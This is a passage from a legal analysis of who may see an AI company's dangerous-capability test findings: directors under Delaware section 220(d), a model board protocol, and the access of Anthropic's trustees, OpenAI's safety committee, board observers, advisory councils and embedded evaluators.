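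If the directors cannot agree, a court can set the conditions, and the director who is suing can propose them. In the Morgans Hotel case, Jason Kalisman suggested three levels of confidentiality, including one for documents that only he could read. A director of an AI company could similarly offer to read the testers' report under an ordinary confidentiality order and the model's answers only in the secure room. A judge would probably give some weight to a procedure the board already had, especially one adopted before the dispute began.

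### A model protocol

The board of the invented company could combine these tools in a resolution like this one:

1. Within two days of confirming a dangerous-capability finding, management briefs all seven directors together. It tells them which model and what kind of harm are involved, how severe the danger is, how good the evidence is, whether the testers disagree, and what management proposes to do.
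2. The board elects two directors to a committee, by a vote of at least four directors. The committee chooses an outside adviser with the right expertise.
3. The two directors and the adviser may read everything, including the model's answers, in a secure room. They make no copies.
4. Within a week they report to all seven directors. Their report leaves out the harmful details, but says whether those details support management's account, what the adviser could not check, and where the three of them disagree.
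5. The full board decides whether to release the model.
6. Any director may ask to see more. If the committee refuses, the minutes record the request, the refusal and the reason, and the full board votes on the request at its next meeting.
7. The board can change or end the arrangement at any time. It ends after 90 days unless the board renews it.
8. Nothing in the resolution limits a director's rights under section 220(d).

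If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking, which is an invented figure, three more readers would raise the total risk of a leak from about 7.7% to 10.5%. If all seven directors read the answers, it would be 14%. The time limits are suggestions. A company with frequent findings might prefer a standing committee to a new one each time.

Management should brief the directors together because separate conversations give a chief executive more control over what each one hears. In a case about the sale of Columbia Pipeline, the chief executive told three directors one at a time that a buyer was still interested. The full board learned little about his dealings with the buyer until its next scheduled meeting. Laster quoted an earlier warning that in private conversations directors "cannot benefit from hearing the questions that other directors ask".

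Without the four-vote requirement, three directors at a meeting of four could create a committee that excluded all the absent directors. The 90-day limit addresses Laster's concern about long exclusions and makes the board reconsider whether the details are still dangerous.

The committee should word its reasons for a refusal carefully, because stockholders can sometimes inspect board and committee minutes. For example, it could write, "The committee refused because the adviser has confirmed that the method works, and no pending decision depends on its steps." This would explain the decision without revealing the pathogen, and would help a judge see later that the committee had considered the request properly.

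### When the chief executive chooses the committee

Suppose the chief executive tells two friendly directors about the pathogen and calls them the safety committee. They are not a committee under section 141(c), because only the board can create one. A court would very likely hold, under the reasoning in *WeWork*, that the chief executive has no authority to keep the finding from the other five directors.

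A board could try to prevent this outcome with a resolution letting the chief executive choose who reads dangerous findings, but the board could still demand the findings or cancel the resolution. Section 122(5), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, makes any delegation of authority to an officer subject to section 141(a), so the chief executive would still work under the board.

If the chief executive recommends two directors and the board elects them without much thought, the committee would probably still be valid, since boards often follow such recommendations. But it would be much less useful if the finding raised questions about the chief executive's own conduct, such as why no one acted on the testers' first warning. A court asked to trust the committee's judgment would examine how independent its members were. The board can reduce this problem by nominating candidates itself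 and letting the committee, not management, hire the adviser.

### When a majority uses danger to exclude a critic

A majority could also use the danger as a pretext. Suppose six directors read the model's answers and vote to withhold them from the seventh, who has often criticized the company's safety testing. Their claim that the answers are too dangerous to share more widely is unconvincing, because a seventh reader adds little risk once six have read them.

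The majority would cite the Market Basket decision, which requires only a rational basis. The critic would answer that the three directors in that case had specific reasons to think Shea would talk to Demoulas, and that disagreeing with management is not evidence that someone leaks. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that "concrete evidence" of planned misuse might justify a different result, but that fear of misuse did not.

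In the Market Basket case, one of the three directors took Shea's objection to the committee as "an admission" that he would share information. Such an objection should carry little weight as evidence in other cases, because almost any director would object to being shut out, including one who has never leaked anything. A board that treated objections this way could justify excluding almost anyone.

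The critic would probably win access to the testers' report in a suit under section 220(d), because the company would have to prove that the critic's purpose was improper. It is less certain that the critic could get the committee dissolved, or the model's answers released without strict conditions. Laster and Zeberkiewicz urge majorities to deliberate carefully before limiting the rights of a director whom a particular investor or group put on the board, and the advice applies equally to a critic.

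If a board decides who will read dangerous details before any exist, it will be easier to tell when a restriction is a pretext for excluding a critical director. The board could choose directors with relevant training, rotate the job every year, or draw two names by lot from directors without a conflict of interest. If the majority changes the rule when the critic's turn comes, it will be fairly obvious that the aim is to exclude the critic.

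### When an excluded director has to vote on a release

Under the protocol, five directors vote on whether to release the model, though they have not read its answers. This is probably lawful if they know how severe the danger is, how good the evidence is and whether the safeguards work. Directors regularly vote on things they have not personally examined, such as the engineering of a bridge.

The vote would be much more vulnerable to challenge if the committee withheld the severity or the evidence, because the five could not then participate meaningfully. They could ask a court to postpone it, and the court might agree. In May 2013, a judge temporarily blocked the Morgans board's hotel deal because of inadequate notice to Kalisman and other failures of process. An excluded director should ask for the delay before the vote, because a later ruling that the vote was improper would do little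 good if people had already downloaded the AI model.

The board could avoid the problem by delegating the release decision to the two directors who have read everything, which Section 141(c) seems to allow. But the other five would still be responsible for overseeing the company's central risk while giving up the most important decision about it. The board would do better to keep the decision and insist on a good summary.

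It is hard to predict what a court would do between these cases. For example, the summary might describe the danger accurately but omit the pathogen's name, which one director considers essential. A court's decision on whether that summary is enough would probably depend on whether the name could change a reasonable director's vote.

### When a director insists on seeing everything

One of the five directors might demand the model's answers as well as a summary. The committee should first ask what the director wants to find out. A director who doubts that the method works could question the adviser directly, and one who suspects that the testers exaggerated could compare their report with their scores. These steps would probably resolve many requests without disclosing the model's answers.

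If the director still wants to read the answers and nothing suggests an improper purpose, the board should probably allow it in the secure room. Section 220(d) does not require directors to show that they need a record, so the adviser's having already read the answers is a weaker reason to refuse than it may seem. Refusing could also lead to a lawsuit, which would expose the material to more people, including lawyers and possibly a judge.

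A court would very likely give the director the testers' report. It would probably also allow supervised reading of the answers, but that is much less certain, because no known case involves a record whose contents could kill people outside the company, and the court's power to set "limitations or conditions" might extend to withholding a few pages. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that it had offered everything else. Accepting the secure room and a ban on copies would help the director.

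### Whether a charter can remove the right in advance

A company might prefer to settle the matter in advance, with a charter clause that bars directors from seeing dangerous information unless management approves. The closest precedent is a century old and concerns stockholders. Penn-Beaver Oil's charter let its directors decide whether stockholders could see the company's books. Edwin Cochran, a stockholder, asked to see them so he could work out what his shares were worth, and the company refused. It relied on a statute that allowed charters to include provisions "limiting and regulating" the powers of stockholders.

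Chief Justice Pennewill (1926) held in *State v. Penn-Beaver Oil Co* that this wording let a company regulate inspection but not abolish it. A charter could require stockholders to have a proper purpose and come at reasonable times. But their right to inspect came from judge-made law, and only a statute could take it away, expressly or by necessary implication. Pennewill therefore disregarded the clause, though he still limited Cochran to the records he needed to value his shares.

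The reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to directors. Stockholders inspect records mainly to protect their own investment, while directors do so to carry out duties they owe to others. A director's right is also now in a statute, and section 220(d) contains no exception allowing a charter to change it. The legislature included such exceptions in section 141, which lets the charter or bylaws change the rules on where boards meet, how they set their own pay and whether they can act without a meeting.

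However, *Penn-Beaver* does not settle the question. Pennewill was interpreting a provision about stockholders' powers, and directors have more freedom to agree to limits because they can negotiate before they accept the job. A court would probably refuse to enforce a complete ban on inspection by directors but uphold a reasonable procedure, such as the secure room. It is harder to predict whether a court would enforce a clause that barred only the harmful details and let the full board lift the bar.

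A company could also try to restrict the details indirectly, by limiting which directors vote on releasing models. The exception in section 141(a) lets a charter give some of the board's powers to someone else, and section 141(d) lets it give some directors more votes than others. If the charter let only three "safety directors" vote on releases, the other four directors would have a harder time arguing that they needed test results to decide on one.

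The four directors would still have other good reasons to ask, because they would approve the company's budget, choose its chief executive and oversee everything the charter had not assigned to others. To remove those reasons, the company would have to transfer so much power that the four would barely have a director's role. The charter exception can therefore narrow the purposes for which a director can request records, but it probably cannot eliminate the right to see them.

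A bylaw would be a weaker basis for a ban than a charter clause. Penn-Beaver Oil had a bylaw that matched its charter clause, but its own lawyer did not claim that the bylaw alone could defeat the right. A bylaw would still be a sensible place for the model protocol, since new directors would know about the procedure before they joined.

### Stockholder agreements

The remaining possibility is a contract. In 2014, before going public, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required his approval for certain decisions and gave him a say in who sat on the board and its committees. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), a stockholder sued in 2023, arguing that the approval requirements violated section 141(a) by taking power from the board, and that the clause on committees also violated section 141(c). In February 2024 the Court of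 Chancery struck down some of the provisions.

The legislature responded with section 122(18) of the Delaware Code. It lets a corporation, "notwithstanding § 141(a)", promise its stockholders by contract that it will not do certain things, or will do them only with someone's approval. But a term is unenforceable if it would be contrary to Delaware law as part of the charter. So if a charter cannot abolish a director's right to inspect records, neither can one of these contracts.

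The section adds that a restriction is not contrary to Delaware law merely because the statute "authorizes or empowers" the board or any director to take the restricted action. From this text, a company could argue that section 220(d) only empowers directors to examine records, so a contract can restrict their access. A director would answer that section 220(d) grants a right, not just permission, and that the contract binds the corporation and the director never signed it. The director's answer seems better, but no reported decision appears to address the point.

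On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling in an opinion by Justice Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). It held that the stockholder had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the provisions were valid, and it did not interpret section 122(18) because that amendment did not apply to pending lawsuits (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

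The court also distinguished between terms that are void from the start and voidable terms, which stand until someone successfully challenges them. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a term is void only if the company had no lawful means of adopting it. A long delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable term but not to a void one. The Delaware Supreme Court repeated the distinction in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, a dispute over investors' rights to approve a company's decisions in advance.

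If *Penn-Beaver* protects directors as well as stockholders, a complete ban on inspection would be void, and a director could challenge it at any time. A narrower restriction might be only voidable, and a director who delays could lose the right to challenge it. A director who joins an AI company and finds such a restriction in its agreements should therefore object promptly rather than wait for a dangerous finding.

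## What trusts, observers and advisory councils may see by contract

People other than directors also oversee AI companies. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, and at OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit Foundation can halt a model's release. Investors sometimes send observers to board meetings, and some companies set up councils of outside experts. Since late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the company.

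Most trustees, observers and advisory council members cannot use section 220(d), because they are not directors of the company that tests the models. They rely mainly on the access that the company has agreed to give them by contract.

| Overseer | Source of the right | Scope | Grounds for refusal | Remedy | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Section 220(d) | Company records | Improper purpose; sometimes privilege | Fast suit, with the burden of proof on the company | The legislature; a charter can perhaps regulate the procedure |
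| Anthropic's trustees | Agreement with the company; special stock | Information that suits the trust's purpose; notice of certain actions | Customer confidences, unreasonable expense, perhaps others | Contract suit; replacing directors | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large supermajority of stockholders |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Terms agreed with two attorneys general; the Foundation's control of the Group | Safety and security | Hard to justify on safety matters | Halting a release; replacing the Group's directors | OpenAI, subject to its commitments to the attorneys general |
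| Board observer | Contract, usually with an investor | Board meetings and papers | Usually privilege, conflicts and trade secrets | Contract suit | The parties |
| Advisory council | Invitation, or a charter the company helped write | What the company provides | Usually few limits on refusal | Public complaint or resignation | Usually the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Contract | Can include systems, models and staff | Anything outside the agreed scope | Publishing a complaint; contract suit | The parties |

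A director's right is the hardest to take away, but an embedded evaluator may see far more of the technical work.

### What Anthropic's trustees may ask for

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Four were filled in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

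The trustees hold Anthropic's Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove directors but carries no economic rights. The trust is a "purpose trust", a Delaware form that serves an aim instead of particular beneficiaries. Its aim is to see that Anthropic strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, write that an agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". They add that the company may withhold some of this for certain purposes, such as keeping customers' information confidential or avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the trust.

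This right is broad. The trust must consider the people Anthropic's conduct affects, so a request for a finding about a pathogen would surely qualify. The right to "resources" might also let trustees ask for staff time or expert help, which section 220(d) does not give directors.

But the trustees have to ask for information. An officer's duty to volunteer it is owed to the board, and the lawyers did not describe a similar duty toward the trust. Trustees who had never heard of a finding would have no reason to request it. They could reduce this problem with a standing request, such as one for notice of every dangerous-capability finding within a week. Complying would take the company little effort, since each notice could be a single paragraph.

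### Whether a hazard claim would fit the agreement

Neither of the lawyers' two examples is about withholding information because it is dangerous. Test results about a pathogen are not a customer's secret, and telling four trustees about them takes almost no effort. But these were only examples, so the full agreement may allow the company to withhold information for other reasons, possibly including public safety.

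Management could also argue that a request for the harmful details is not "reasonably appropriate", because the trustees' main job is to choose directors and they do not need a laboratory method for that. This seems right for the method itself, but it is a poor argument for hiding the finding's existence or severity. Trustees deciding whether to keep a director would want to know how well that director had supervised a dangerous model.

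A company's claim that a finding is too hazardous to share is somewhat stronger against trustees than against directors. Trustees do not vote on most releases, so they need less detail, and they have no general statutory right to the same records. The strength of the claim also depends on who the trustees are. Stubbs, for example, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, and may be better at keeping technical secrets than many directors.

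The agreement lets "the company" withhold information, which leaves open who decides when to do so. Unless the agreement names someone, the board should make the final decision, because it directs the company's business. A chief executive who cited the agreement to refuse the trustees information could not use it to overrule the board. Under Delaware law, every contract also includes an implied promise of good faith, so the company could not lawfully use an exception as a pretext for hiding an embarrassing result.

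### The October 2026 filing

The public could not read the trust's terms for its first three years. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque on October 22, 2026. Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later and went public on November 19.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the filing had 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement. Rijo's list does not include a separate information agreement like the one the lawyers described. The access terms may be in the trust agreement itself, or in a contract that Anthropic did not file. Press accounts of the filing focus on who controls the company, so the lawyers' 2023 description remains the fullest published summary of what trustees may see, though it may be out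 of date.

The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each enforce the trust agreement, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Other stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that stake would probably cost on the order of $100 billion. In practice, trustees who want information will have to enforce their rights themselves, normally through an ordinary contract suit. Such a suit is slower than a case under section 220(d) and requires them to prove that the company broke the agreement.

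### Advance notice and approval of risk reports

Trustees also have a right to hear about some decisions before they take effect. In 2023, Anthropic said that the Class T stock includes "protective provisions" requiring notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), whose pseudonymous writer read the charter in force shortly before the share sale, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to stop the action.

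This notice covers what the company is about to do and would not necessarily reveal what its testers have found. If testers discovered that an unreleased model could help with a pathogen and management kept the model on the company's own servers, there might be no transfer to report. Even a notice of a planned transfer might not include that finding.

The trustees have a more useful power under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and another officer usually decide whether a risk report is adequate, but according to Sharma, the trust must also approve any report that needs board approval because it relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. The trustees can withhold approval until they have seen enough evidence, which is much quicker than suing.

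That power comes from a company policy, which trustees may be unable to enforce in court. The power also would not cover a release that management justified on other grounds, such as by arguing that the safeguards work.

Outside these formal powers, the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks, according to Kahn. What an adviser sees depends heavily on whether those leaders ask for advice. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and management could describe one model's test results as a day-to-day matter. But Anthropic gave the careful evaluation of models for catastrophic risks as an example of the trust's proper concerns.

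Trustees who think management has told them too little could also complain publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trust, which would be an obvious place for such a complaint.

### Who can rewrite the trust's terms

In 2023 there were three ways to amend the trust agreement and the trust's main contracts with the company, according to the lawyers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
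- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The trustees can now elect four of the seven directors, so the second method should no longer be available. The third method worried critics from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The lawyers had defended the provision as a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The required supermajority was to grow over time.

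This concern remains after the filing. The seven founders now have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the 2023 rules still apply to the access terms, people other than the trustees could reduce what the trustees may see. Directors' inspection rights, by contrast, come from section 220(d), a statute that Anthropic's stockholders cannot repeal.

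### The trust as a stockholder

The trustees hold stock, so they can also ask to inspect records as stockholders, though since 2025 that right has mostly been limited to formal documents. They could probably get a risk report that Anthropic's directors had voted on, but would have much more trouble getting a test report that the board had never seen.

They would also need a proper purpose. Class T stock pays nothing, so they could not claim to be valuing their shares. But they could reasonably argue that they need to know how the directors have handled a danger to decide whom to elect, since voting for directors is their stock's main right.

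### The directors the trust elects

Trustees have a better chance of learning about a finding if they ask a director. According to loops, the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan by October 2026, though Liddell's election was inferred from the other appointments. KSL reports that Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust had apparently elected every member of the committee most likely to hear about a dangerous model.

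These directors can inspect Anthropic's records under section 220(d). They can probably also share what they learn with the trustees, because the trust elects them with its own votes. However, no court appears to have applied that rule to a stockholder without an economic interest. Even if the rule applies, a director should think carefully before sharing harmful details. It would usually be enough to tell the trustees that a finding exists, how severe it is, and whether the board has received good evidence.

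The trustees cannot order a director to request a record, because a director owes duties to the corporation and all its stockholders and must decide independently whether a request makes sense. But the trustees can replace a director who shows no interest in safety, which gives them considerable influence.

That influence is weaker for one of their four seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of the holder without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee.

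A vacancy can matter even more. In October 2026 one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly on whether to make management disclose a finding, he could have cast the deciding vote even if he wanted to withhold it, unless the dispute counted as a conflict. Trustees who care about the board's access to information should fill empty seats quickly.

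If management has hidden the finding from the whole board, directors cannot pass it on to the trustees. The trustees' own right to request information is more valuable in that case, because they can question the company directly.

Some trustees may be less willing than others to ask awkward questions. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing indicates that this affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its management. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

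### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Directors of the OpenAI Foundation can inspect the Foundation's records under section 220(d). But OpenAI Group is a separate corporation, so a Foundation director who wants the Group's test results also needs a right to the Group's information.

Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the Group's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California wanted some directors who did not. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the Foundation had a year to have at least two such directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano does not have a vote on the Group's board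 either.

There is a good reason to keep some directors off the Group's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But this means Kolter and Christiano, who should be the least influenced by profits, have no statutory right to the Group's records.

Kolter and Christiano are non-voting observers on the Group's board, not directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, Kolter can attend all of the board's meetings and receives the information its directors get about safety. The observers therefore have nearly the same access as the directors, as long as management is open with the board. If management withheld a finding from the directors, the observers would not receive it either, and they could not use section 220(d) to demand it from the Group.

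Kolter's committee has a stronger basis for requesting information. According to Stokel-Walker, it can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. It cannot use these powers sensibly without knowing what the model can do, so management would find it very hard to justify withholding findings from the committee as too hazardous to share, except perhaps for the harmful details. If management refused, the committee could also halt the release.

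The committee has to learn of the danger in time, though. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone the company designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee would need a rule requiring staff to tell it about serious findings before that decision. The rule should also cover models that OpenAI does not plan to release, since a research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

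The Foundation can also get access through its control of the Group's board. It could ask the Group's directors to obtain a record, and replace them if they refused. Its stake of about 26% in the Group gives it a stockholder's inspection right too, but that right would be a poor substitute for control of the board.

Once the Group gives the Foundation a report, the report is probably one of the Foundation's records. Any Foundation director could then ask to see it under section 220(d), even if the Group meant it only for Kolter's committee. To limit who reads a pathogen method, the Group should let committee members read it at the Group's offices instead of sending them a copy.

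OpenAI made its October 2025 commitments to the two attorneys general, so it cannot drop them as easily as it could change an internal policy. If OpenAI broke them, the attorneys general could sue, but an individual Foundation director probably could not, because the promises were to the states. A director who thought the Group was giving the committee too little information could still complain to either attorney general, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that its attorney general is willing to act.

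### Board observers

Other observers have weaker positions than Kolter and Christiano. An observer attends board meetings and usually receives the directors' papers, but cannot vote. Investors often ask for an observer seat when they want to follow a company closely without taking on a director's duties.

The contract normally lets the company exclude the observer at times. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, which many startups adapt, allows a company to withhold papers or close part of a meeting to protect privileged communications and trade secrets, or because of a conflict of interest. A report on an unreleased AI model would often contain trade secrets, so management could keep it from an observer without claiming that disclosure would be hazardous.

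*Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019) shows how differently the law can treat observers and directors. Tibet Pharmaceuticals sold shares to the public with the help of a broker, which placed two non-voting observers on its board. Investors later sued the observers because the offering documents had left out serious financial problems, including a subsidiary's default on a bank loan. Federal securities law makes directors and people who perform "similar functions" liable for such omissions.

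The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for the observers because they could not vote, their loyalty was to the broker, and stockholders could not vote them out. The case concerned liability, not access to records. But Delaware judges base a director's inspection right on the director's duties, so an observer who does not owe those duties would struggle to claim it.

Contractual seats can also end quickly. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor at the time, took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after the upheaval of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. Microsoft also builds its own AI products, so OpenAI would have had an ordinary commercial reason to keep some technical details from Microsoft's observer.

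### Advisory councils and Meta's Oversight Board

Members of an advisory council often have even less protection, because the company can abolish the council. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019, and dissolved it nine days later after employees objected to one of its members. A company can also ignore its advisers. In June 2022, nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. A majority of the board had recently advised against a much more limited police trial.

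Meta's Oversight Board has a stronger position than either. It reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and a trust that Meta funded pays for its work. Its members are not Meta's directors, but its charter lets it request information it reasonably needs for its deliberations. Meta has also promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

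In 2021 the Oversight Board learned that Facebook, now Meta, had not given it important information about cross-check, a program that gave posts by some prominent users an extra review before they could be removed. When Facebook asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump, it did not mention cross-check until the board asked whether his account had received special treatment. It then said the program applied to only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that cross-check covered millions of users.

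The Oversight Board complained publicly the next month that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" and had sometimes supplied incomplete information or none. The board had asked Facebook 156 questions about the cases it decided by the end of June. Facebook answered 130 fully and 12 partly, and declined to answer 14. This high response rate did little good on a subject where the board did not know enough to recognize an incomplete answer.

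The complaint led Facebook to promise to share documents about cross-check, and the Oversight Board published a long critical review of the program in December 2022. But the review came more than a year after the complaint, and it took a leak to start the process. A similar council overseeing dangerous AI models might learn of a problem only after the company had released the model.

This is a reason for caution about the option in the EU's code of practice that lets a company give its oversight role to an independent council instead of a board committee. The council's members would then need a contract that gave them a right at least as strong as a director's right to information, required management to report findings, provided a quick way to settle disputes, and barred changes to the terms during a dispute.

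### Evaluators who work inside the company

The outsiders with the best technical access are probably the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

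OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access can go well beyond a director's statutory right to records. An evaluator with employee-like access may be able to try a model and question the people who tested it, and can spend weeks on a question that a director would have minutes to consider at a meeting. The board as a whole could order the same access for its members, but most directors lack the time and training to use it.

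Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position. Bank examiners get their authority from law, so a bank cannot send them away. METR's staff work under an arrangement Anthropic chose to offer, and METR would have to rely on its terms if Anthropic wanted to end it early. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also hesitate to publish harsh criticism, although METR has publicly criticized an Anthropic risk report.

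These arrangements weaken a company's argument that telling its directors about a dangerous capability is too hazardous. A company that lets six outside evaluators work almost like employees cannot easily argue that its seven directors are too many people to tell about a finding's severity. Management could reply that the evaluators need technical details for their work and know how to handle them safely. That would justify withholding a pathogen method from the directors, but not withholding what the evaluators concluded.

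Directors should also make sure that they don't, by default, get reports with the redactions meant for the public. If an evaluator gives the company a full report and publishes a shorter version, the full report is very likely a company record, and a director can request it under section 220(d). If the evaluator keeps the full version, the director may have nothing to inspect. A board can avoid this by having the contract require evaluators to give directors their unredacted conclusions and to meet with them without management present.
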